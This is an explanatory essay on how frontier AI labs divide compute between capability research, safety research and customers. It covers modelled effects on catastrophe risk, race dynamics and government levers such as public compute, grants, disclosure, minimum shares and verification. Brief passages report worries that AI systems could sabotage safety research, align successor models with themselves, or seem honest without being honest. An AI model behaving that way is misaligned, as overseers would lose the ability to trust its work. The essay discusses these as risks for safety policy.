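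The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American frontier labs be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group worked out its proposals in about a week and gives both figures only as examples. The 70% minimum would let companies keep earning money while capability research slows. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability. It would rise to something like 25% once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

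Members of the same group later proposed limiting capability research instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a 15% cap from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay the fastest stage of AI progress by a year. In their example, a lab cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for other research, including safety, rises only from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and the main benefit for safety is the extra time.

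The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes committing 25% of compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is the midpoint of a range taken from nuclear power plants, where safety often takes at least 20% to 30% of capital costs. The comparison is weak because nuclear engineers mostly pay for things they know how to build, such as backup cooling systems, while alignment researchers are still looking for methods that work.

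### Asking for time instead

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. He doesn't propose a share of compute for safety research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can now usefully study them.

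The "year or two" is also a judgment, and people who agree that AI should slow down dispute it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland is replying to Amodei's second essay, in which Amodei rejects a pause and suggests speed limits, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. On its own, the waiting period would therefore provide much less time than Amodei wants.

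Giving safety research more chips can also give it more time, depending on where the chips come from. If a lab moves them from capability research, it can do more safety research and has longer to do it, because its new models arrive later. Reassigning chips used to serve customers also allows more safety research, but it keeps new models on schedule and so adds no time.

### Three uses for the same chips

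Gan compares these two sources in a model of one frontier lab and a regulator. The lab starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The modeled period begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. With the starting shares, the period lasts 18 months. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

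The pace of capability research is:

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

Here x is capability research's share, K is the lab's total compute, and φ is how productive research is with the current model. Gan assumes φ rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it at one half. If the lab halves capability research's share, the pace falls to √0.5, or about 71%, of what it was.

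A lab that halves its research share from the start finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. Without growth in compute, it would take about 25.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower lab reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

### Danger and safety knowledge

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger in any month is:

danger = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

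The first part, h, is the risk of having a model of a given capability at all, since a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Gan calls this state risk. The second part, k × pace, is step risk, which comes from training each more capable model. Slower research leaves total step risk unchanged, because the lab still takes the same steps, but it adds state risk because the lab spends more months at each capability level.

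S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk. With a 5% share for safety research, eight months of learning halves the danger that a given model would otherwise pose. Learning speeds up with the safety share, s:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

At the starting share, half of a lab's learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying the models its customers use. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share to 20% only doubles it. The lab then learns 50% faster overall (½ + ½ × 2 = 1.5) and needs a little over five months to halve the danger.

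The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab. Gan also caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months. That value grows with the square root of the compute behind the service, so the first units of compute are worth the most. Cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% therefore takes away 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value.

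### Why the end of the period decides who should pay

Moving a chip to safety research reduces danger more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers, because safety researchers also get more time before each new level of capability. At the allocation Gan studies, where safety research already has 14.8% of the compute, the reduction is 25% larger.

But it also makes customers wait. Gan assumes that once AI reaches the last stage, the lab no longer needs capability research and can give those chips to customers. If customers can use all of them at once, their share jumps to 95%, so they lose that extra service for every month of delay. They lose much less from the delay if they can't use more chips than they already have.

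| After the last stage | Customers' share | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | The same, if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of them | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking chips for safety research from customers is as good as taking them from capability research when customers would end up with 63.5%. If customers would get more than that, they should give up the chips. If they would get less, capability research should give up some too.

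This argument's weakest assumption is that capability research ends. A company with AI that outperforms top experts might well use it to build even better AI. In the main case, Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the same moment. If the danger continues, the threshold rises only slightly, to at most 66.2%, but the chance of catastrophe is far higher.

### What early spending achieves

Gan runs the model with several different values for the chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the table, all the extra chips come from customers, who lose 11.5% of their service.

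| Safety's share of compute | Starting from 75% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% | 6% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% | 5% |

The early schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Using compute for safety early works better because what the lab learns at the start protects it from then on. Customers also lose less, because the lab has fewer chips at the start and its models are less useful.

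With this limit on lost service, cutting capability research as well would lower the 51% chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Those cuts matter much more if customers can lose six times as much service. Taking chips only from customers then lowers the chance to 30%. Taking them from capability research too lowers it to 21% if customers can later use all the freed chips, and to about 15% if they can use none.

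### Judgments behind the results

The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, having outside assessors enforce a limit on risk reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect.

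The model can't show whether safety research works, because it assumes a success rate. If the same pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the early schedule would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%. If the pause reduced the risk to 30%, that chance would be 43%.

The 25% starting point is a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5% to 10%. These estimates are for somewhat different questions from Gan's, which is about a lab that is already automating its research at full speed.

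The starting probability doesn't affect who should give up the chips, and neither does changing the length of the period to anything between 9 and 36 months. Other assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Main case | Capability research should pay, whatever customers can use | Customers should pay, even if they can't use freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's starting share | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
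| Response of the pace to compute (ε) | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent for the value of service | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% | Above 30.2% | – |
| Productivity of safety research | 100% | – | Below 13.6% |

A lab with a large capability programme should take chips for safety research from that programme, because the larger the programme is, the less each lost chip delays progress. Gan concludes that Anthropic's chips should come from capability research, since at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But the 73% covers more than research, so the research share could still be below 64%.

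Evidence on prices also favours taking chips from research rather than from serving customers. When the price of language-model output falls by 1%, customers' use soon rises by only slightly more than 1%. This suggests that they value extra service much less than the service they already have, so cutting existing service further would harm them. Their use may rise more over several years.

Safety research also has to be productive enough to justify slowing capability research. If a lab moves a little compute from capability research to safety and learns nothing that reduces the danger, the move increases the risk, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

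### Do safety researchers have enough good experiments?

OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it had too little compute, but other safety researchers may be short of people or ideas. If a lab raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% overnight, the same researchers would have five times as many chips. In Gan's scenario they would soon have more chips anyway, because a constant share would provide eight times as much compute after 18 months.

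The next table compares learning speeds under Gan's formula when half of the learning needs no dedicated compute (the main case) and when nine-tenths needs none.

| Safety's share of compute | Half needs no compute | Nine-tenths needs no compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 1.22 |

If most progress depends on people thinking, the 25% share in the AI Futures Project's example speeds up learning by only 12%. A shortage of people is therefore a good objection to reserving a minimum share of compute for safety, but not to slowing capability research. It supports Amodei's request for time, because people who are short of ideas can still use more of it. Gan's threshold for taking chips from capability research also rises to 116% in this case, so capability research should give up the chips regardless of how much compute customers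 can use.

Some safety work can use a lot of chips without many more people. The AI Futures Project gives large experiments and monitoring models while they run as examples. A 25% share would be much easier to use up if monitoring counted towards it, but the group wants that minimum to go to published research.

Slowing capability research could also slow safety research, an argument Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Alignment researchers eventually need methods for systems at least as capable as people, and it is hard to tell whether results from weaker models will carry over. Amodei accepts the same point about the models of 2023 in his comparison with bacteria. The disagreement is about whether today's models are good enough to keep researchers busy for a year or two.

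### When safety work makes models more capable

Extra compute for safety can also improve capability, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. In its example, the AI Futures Project gives 25% of compute to safety research and 5% to capability research. It assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5% given directly to capability research would, which doubles the effective amount to 10%.

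By Gan's formulas, a lab that puts 5% of its compute into capability research would take about 33 months to reach the last stage instead of 18. If its safety research had the assumed side effect, it would take about 28 months, removing about a third of the delay. The side effect matters most in plans that cut capability research sharply. In Gan's main case, where capability research keeps 50%, it speeds up progress by only about 2%.

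The AI Futures Project's main remedy is to make companies publish the research they do with their safety chips. A company that secretly used those chips for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. But companies won't test safety methods on their most valuable secret code if they have to publish it, so they may learn less about the models they sell. The group would let outside auditors approve some exceptions.

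### If rivals don't follow

The lab Gan describes has no commercial aims, and only the 12-month limit on delay represents its rival. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped supports a limit of about that length. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks catching up would take longer because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

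Real companies also have to decide whether to slow down while others race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed, which can explain why a lab might refuse to move chips from speed to safety on its own. The model leaves out customers, so it can't show whether the compute for safety should come from serving them or from capability research.

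Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose ten firms are racing, and there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 200, even those that stayed out. Otherwise the winner gets 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 0.4 × 200 = 80. A firm that joins faces the same risk but has a one in ten chance of winning if there is no disaster, which is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, so it expects to lose 74. Joining is better for each firm if its decision hardly changes the risk, though all ten would prefer that nobody raced.

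In this model, giving every firm more compute always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes the outcome safer, because they use part of the extra compute for safety, but when many firms are racing, it makes the outcome more dangerous. A firm can make the outcome safer by convincingly committing to spend more on safety, because its competitors should then slow down too. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, adds that companies may support common rules out of self-interest, since such rules reduce the pressure to keep up. That is a reason to ask who benefits from the rules, though it doesn't make them bad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

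The chance for AI companies to slow down together may not last. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two equally advanced firms that can each choose any speed from a full stop to a race. In the model, both firms pause while their technology is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race once it is far beyond that point. Even very fast progress in safety doesn't rule out a race. If the model is right, it would be risky to wait for a large gap between capability and safety before asking companies to stop.

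These results are compatible with Tsoy's finding that competition can raise spending on safety, because Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophes. In the race models, a disaster hurts every firm, so a careful firm gets little protection from its own caution.

### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems could do safety research on their own, a lab could use computing power in place of researchers, and a shortage of people would matter much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI was already aiming for this in 2023, and Google DeepMind has also written about using AI to improve or replace human oversight. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argues that safety progress takes time and that automated alignment research would help a lot.

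In Gan's main case, the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, so it doesn't increase as the lab buys more chips. In one variation, the part of learning that uses compute grows with the amount of compute, as it might if AI systems did the work. This lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 59%. If safety gets 14.5% of compute throughout, taken from customers, the variation lowers the chance from 58% to 35%.

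Automation could also change when a lab should use its safety compute. In the main case, Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive but don't make safety research any more productive. This assumption helps explain why using the compute early looks so good. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's model, safety's share of compute should rise relative to customers' only if safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough.

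The main doubt about using AI for safety research is whether people could trust the results. The AI Futures Project worries that AI systems may become able to sabotage research and align the next model with themselves instead of people. Lifland calls companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". A lab can check a proof with a program such as Lean, but it has no such test for whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at seeming honest.

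Even honest mistakes would be a problem in large numbers. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 50 work. Reviewers accept all 50 but also wrongly accept a tenth of the other 950. Only about a third of the 145 accepted methods would work. If the systems were good at making bad methods look convincing, and reviewers accepted half of the failures, fewer than one in ten accepted methods would work. Doubling the compute would produce more methods without increasing the share that work, so a lab would have to use some of it to develop better ways of checking.

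## What can governments and funders do to change the allocation?

Governments and funders can fairly easily provide more money and computing power for neglected research through grants and public supercomputers. Making companies use more of their own chips for safety research is much harder, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell what an experiment is for.

### Public compute

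Public compute programmes give researchers time on computers that a government owns or rents. They could ease the shortage that keeps most academics from testing new ways to train large models, but only if the computers are big enough.

The United States began piloting the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, mostly by sharing out time on existing supercomputers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the original machines together matched about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 of them by the end of that year. NAIRR projects could use the machines only part of the time, so they got about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of a 100-day training run on 10,000 modern chips. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close that October.

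The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The winning projects included work on the safety and security of language models, along with applied research in other fields (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). The National Science Foundation (NSF) now lists interpretability, security and trust together as one of the programme's four goals. The others are to speed up discovery, train workers and make more use of public and private computing resources. None of the goals has a fixed share of the compute.

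NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That $7 million a year pays for a shared website, training, support and the coordination of computers that others provide, so it won't buy many chips. The pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators. If they had all used the original machines at once, each would have had the equivalent of five or six H100s, not many more than the four GPUs a typical academic could already use.

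Britain's AI Research Resource is free for researchers and small companies. In April 2026 it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, the same as at its launch nine months earlier, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government has committed over £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT, 2026).

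Part of the expansion will support new kinds of hardware. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes a £750 million supercomputer that will combine ordinary AI chips with chips specialised for inference. About £150 million will go to an advance market commitment, a government promise to buy a new product if a company can make it. Another £250 million will buy more specialised hardware later. This helps new chip companies, but their chips will probably run the same large neural networks more cheaply. The plan doesn't set aside any computing time for safety research.

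The European Union's plans are much bigger. It wants up to seven very large data centres, called AI "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. None exists yet, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives February 4, 2027 as the last deadline for bids.

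Public money would cover about €10 billion of the €30 billion cost of Europe's seven planned AI gigafactories (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm so far, though member states should match it. In return, public bodies will get computing time at the sites, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, but they will probably control only a minority of the total computing time. The scheme's main purpose is to let Europe train frontier models without depending on the United States, so it would add more to the large-model approach than to its rivals.

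SB 53, a California law of September 2025, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", as CalMatters quotes it. The cluster has no computers yet. A group of 14 experts is supposed to recommend, by January 1, 2027, how it should work and which users and projects it should support. But the state can't appoint the group until the legislature provides money, and the legislature had not done so when the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, last updated its page.

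Klinger and colleagues list public compute as one way to keep academics independent of companies. Public compute lets a wider range of people do AI research, but most of them already use neural networks, so without further rules it may not do much for other methods or for safety.

An agency that controls a computer can easily reserve part of it for safety research. For example, a tenth of the Nvidia chips in Bristol would provide about 4.8 million chip-hours a year, worth about $9.5 million at $2 an hour. Reserving them would need no new money, but other researchers would lose that time.

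### Grants and prizes

Funders can also pay directly for research that others neglect. In 2023 the NSF began Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme partly funded by Coefficient Giving. In 2024 the NSF gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers study the inner workings of large open models without owning the chips to run them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, but did not give it a budget. Federal support for this research has continued under a new president, though mostly as separate projects and stated priorities.

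It is hard to tell how much research such grants add. Few of the safety papers at leading conferences acknowledge Coefficient, the largest safety funder. But grants can have effects beyond the papers they pay for, such as training students who later find other funding.

Governments could also pay for safety work inside companies. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations on automated AI research. It wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body. CAISI could then subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. At $2 an hour per chip, the whole $84 million would rent about 4,800 chips for a year, and CAISI would have many other things to pay for.

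A subsidy can also replace money that a lab would have spent anyway. If a lab planned to use 100 units of compute for alignment and the government pays for 30, the lab can cut its own contribution to 70 and use the other 30 for capability research. A contract could require the lab to maintain its own spending, but the government would need to know how much the lab had planned to spend.

A funder who offers a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to guess which team or method will work. DARPA's speech recognition contests, in which teams competed for grants, show how strongly this kind of competition can influence a field. Klinger and colleagues suggest new benchmarks that reward the strengths of other designs. The ARC puzzles, which test learning from a few examples, already do this to some extent.

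Prizes work only when judges can measure success. Judges can check whether a program correctly identifies training runs from a data centre's power use, but they can't easily check whether a model would be honest if nobody were watching. Teams also need money to do the work before they win, so IFP proposes both small prizes open to anyone and a larger contest that gives selected teams a budget and hardware. Both would reward tools that verify how data centres use their chips.

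### Access to frontier models

Outside researchers with enough money and chips may still be unable to study the most important models, because companies rarely share the numbers inside a model or records of how people use it.

So far, companies have mostly decided which outside evaluators to let in. METR could measure how quickly Anthropic was improving its models only because Anthropic invited it, and a company can decline to invite a critic.

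IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier labs, though mainly to keep the government informed. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model for independent research. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A similar rule for chatbots could help with subjects that are hard to study from outside, such as addiction to them.

The main drawback is security, because a copy of a leading model is extremely valuable and users' conversations are private. Researchers could work on the company's own computers instead of taking data away, but the company would then have to provide staff and chips. Access also doesn't change how the company divides its own compute, although it lets outsiders do much more with the money they have.

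### Disclosure

Nobody outside the frontier labs knows how much most of them spend on safety. If the labs published the figures, investors, employees and governments could compare them and put pressure on the labs that spend least.

IFP recommends that companies publish how they divide their compute among activities such as early training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. It does not want the law to require this, and would limit compulsory disclosure to matters such as risk management and safety incidents. Safety research isn't one of its example categories, so a company could publish the breakdown without revealing how much compute goes to safety research.

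Voluntary disclosure has a poor record elsewhere in AI. For example, the emissions fields on Hugging Face's model pages are mostly empty. The closest thing to a trial of such disclosure for safety research is Anthropic's one-week estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety.

If each company chooses its own definition of safety research, the one with the broadest definition will look the safest. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring separate figures for alignment, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring and refusal training. Readers could then decide which to count as safety research. Companies could still put a project in the wrong category, but they would have to make a more specific false claim.

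### Minimum shares

A government could require each company to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research. Proposed minimums have ranged from about 5% to 25%, but no company has yet had to meet one.

The closest precedent is the Human Genome Project. When the United States began the project in 1990, it set aside 3% of the budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the research. Congress later required the National Institutes of Health to spend at least 5% of its genome research budget on such studies. The rule created a lasting field of study, though critics complained that the field had little influence on policy. It was also fairly easy to enforce, because the government was dividing its own money and anyone could tell a study of genetic discrimination from a project to sequence DNA.

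A minimum safety share for AI companies would be much harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does. As an alternative to compulsory publication, it suggests that auditors could check that the work is really about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using the results to make its models more capable. The government would adjust the minimum share accordingly.

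The group would also let companies donate the compute to non-profit safety organisations, which would have less reason to use it for capability research. But these organisations might struggle to use so much. 25% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 would be about $1.4 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year.

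The group also proposes a minimum share of computing power for customers, but this has a different loophole. A lab could sell computing time to another company that uses it to generate training data and then sells the data back. The chips would count as serving a customer while helping the lab build its next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

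### Taxes and tax credits

A tax on chips or computing time would make large training runs more expensive and raise money for other research. A 1% tax on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $89 million, slightly more than IFP wants CAISI to receive in a year.

A tax on compute would probably have little effect on what labs work on. Under a 10% tax, a lab with a fixed budget could buy about 9% less compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, this would raise a language model's loss by only about 0.5%. A much higher tax would have more effect, but labs could avoid it by training in another country. A compute tax would also make safety research more expensive unless the government exempted it, which would require officials to decide which work qualified.

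Governments can use tax credits to make neglected research cheaper. In 1983 the US Orphan Drug Act gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of testing drugs for rare diseases, and seven years of exclusive sales for approved drugs. Only about ten such drugs had reached the market in the previous decade, and hundreds have done so since. The credit and the exclusive sales were introduced together, so it's hard to know how much each contributed. Critics accuse some companies of dividing common diseases into narrow categories to qualify. AI companies could similarly describe ordinary product work as safety research to claim a tax credit.

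### Checking how companies use their chips

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

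The statement doesn't propose a share of compute for safety research, but IFP interprets "pacing" as a way to move resources. If automated AI research passed an agreed level of risk, companies would shift chips and people from the most dangerous work to safety research or to serving customers. IFP wants CAISI to prepare guidelines for this in advance, including how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. IFP doesn't think the evidence yet justifies putting such a plan into effect.

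Any agreement to move compute will depend on whether others can check that companies comply. Counting chips is the easiest part, because leading chips come from very few manufacturers and large data centres are hard to hide. Cloud providers can often tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, because a large training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while inference rises and falls with customer requests during the day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because much of it is inference.

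IFP describes several better methods, none of them ready for use. Metering a data centre's power use could help show what kind of job it is running. Secure parts of a chip could confirm how a company has used the chip. An AI system could inspect secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of computing jobs to see whether the results match what the company reported. If 5% of the reports were false, a sample of 100 jobs would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one false report (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on methods like these. It proposes a contest in which teams with small data centres make mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for catching another team cheating.

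These methods can show what a chip computed, but not why the company wanted the result. Training a model to write better programs and training it to admit its mistakes might use the same chips, software and amount of power. A lab could therefore meet a quota by relabeling other work as safety work. In this invented example, a lab has 100 units of compute and must use 25 for safety.

| Work | Units used | Units labelled as safety before the quota | Units labelled as safety after the quota |
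|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Monitoring the lab's own AI agents | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Refusal training and routine tests | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training models to make fewer mistakes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything else | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 6 | 25 |

A lab can meet a minimum for safety research by relabeling existing work, without reallocating any computing power. The labels wouldn't be absurd, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is more reliable. A limit on total training compute is much easier to check than a safety minimum, because inspectors don't need to know the purpose of each job.

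### Would officials choose well?

Klinger and colleagues, who support policies to preserve variety in AI research, name three hurdles for them: incentives, information and scale.

Policymakers have much the same incentives as companies. They want economic growth and a strong national AI industry, and today's most successful technology is the most likely to provide both soon. The idea of a race between countries adds to the pressure to back it. The EU's gigafactories are a good example.

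Officials also know less about a project than the researchers proposing it, who can exaggerate how good and how unusual it is to get a grant. Ideas from outside the mainstream are especially hard to judge because fewer experts understand them. A programme meant to support such ideas may therefore waste more money than an ordinary one.

Public budgets are also small compared with what companies spend. Even if the EU raises all €30 billion for its gigafactories, that will be about 5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone. Klinger and colleagues therefore suggest combining research funding with rules that change what companies want to develop, such as penalties for algorithm failures, environmental damage and heavy use of personal data. Penalties for failures seem the most likely of these to change which AI methods companies develop,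 since even a high carbon price would add little to the cost of training.

Opponents of intervention can point to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Beginning in 1982, the Japanese government spent about $400 million over ten years on computers designed for logic programming, a form of symbolic AI. The project produced working machines, but it had little commercial effect because ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people needed special ones.

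Supporters can point to Canada's funding of neural network research. In 2004, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets much of its money from government, started a programme on them under Geoffrey Hinton. It paid for a small group, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet and work together. In 2012, Hinton and two students built AlexNet, the network that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning.

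Japan's government chose one design and paid to build it, while CIFAR spent much less and let researchers decide what to try. This suggests that governments do better when they fund several approaches with small amounts than when they try to choose the best one in advance. But two cases are weak evidence, and people remember CIFAR's programme partly because neural networks succeeded.

Governments can also favour an approach without meaning to. The chips in most public supercomputers suit neural networks much better than symbolic methods, so a government that buys thousands of them is favouring neural networks.
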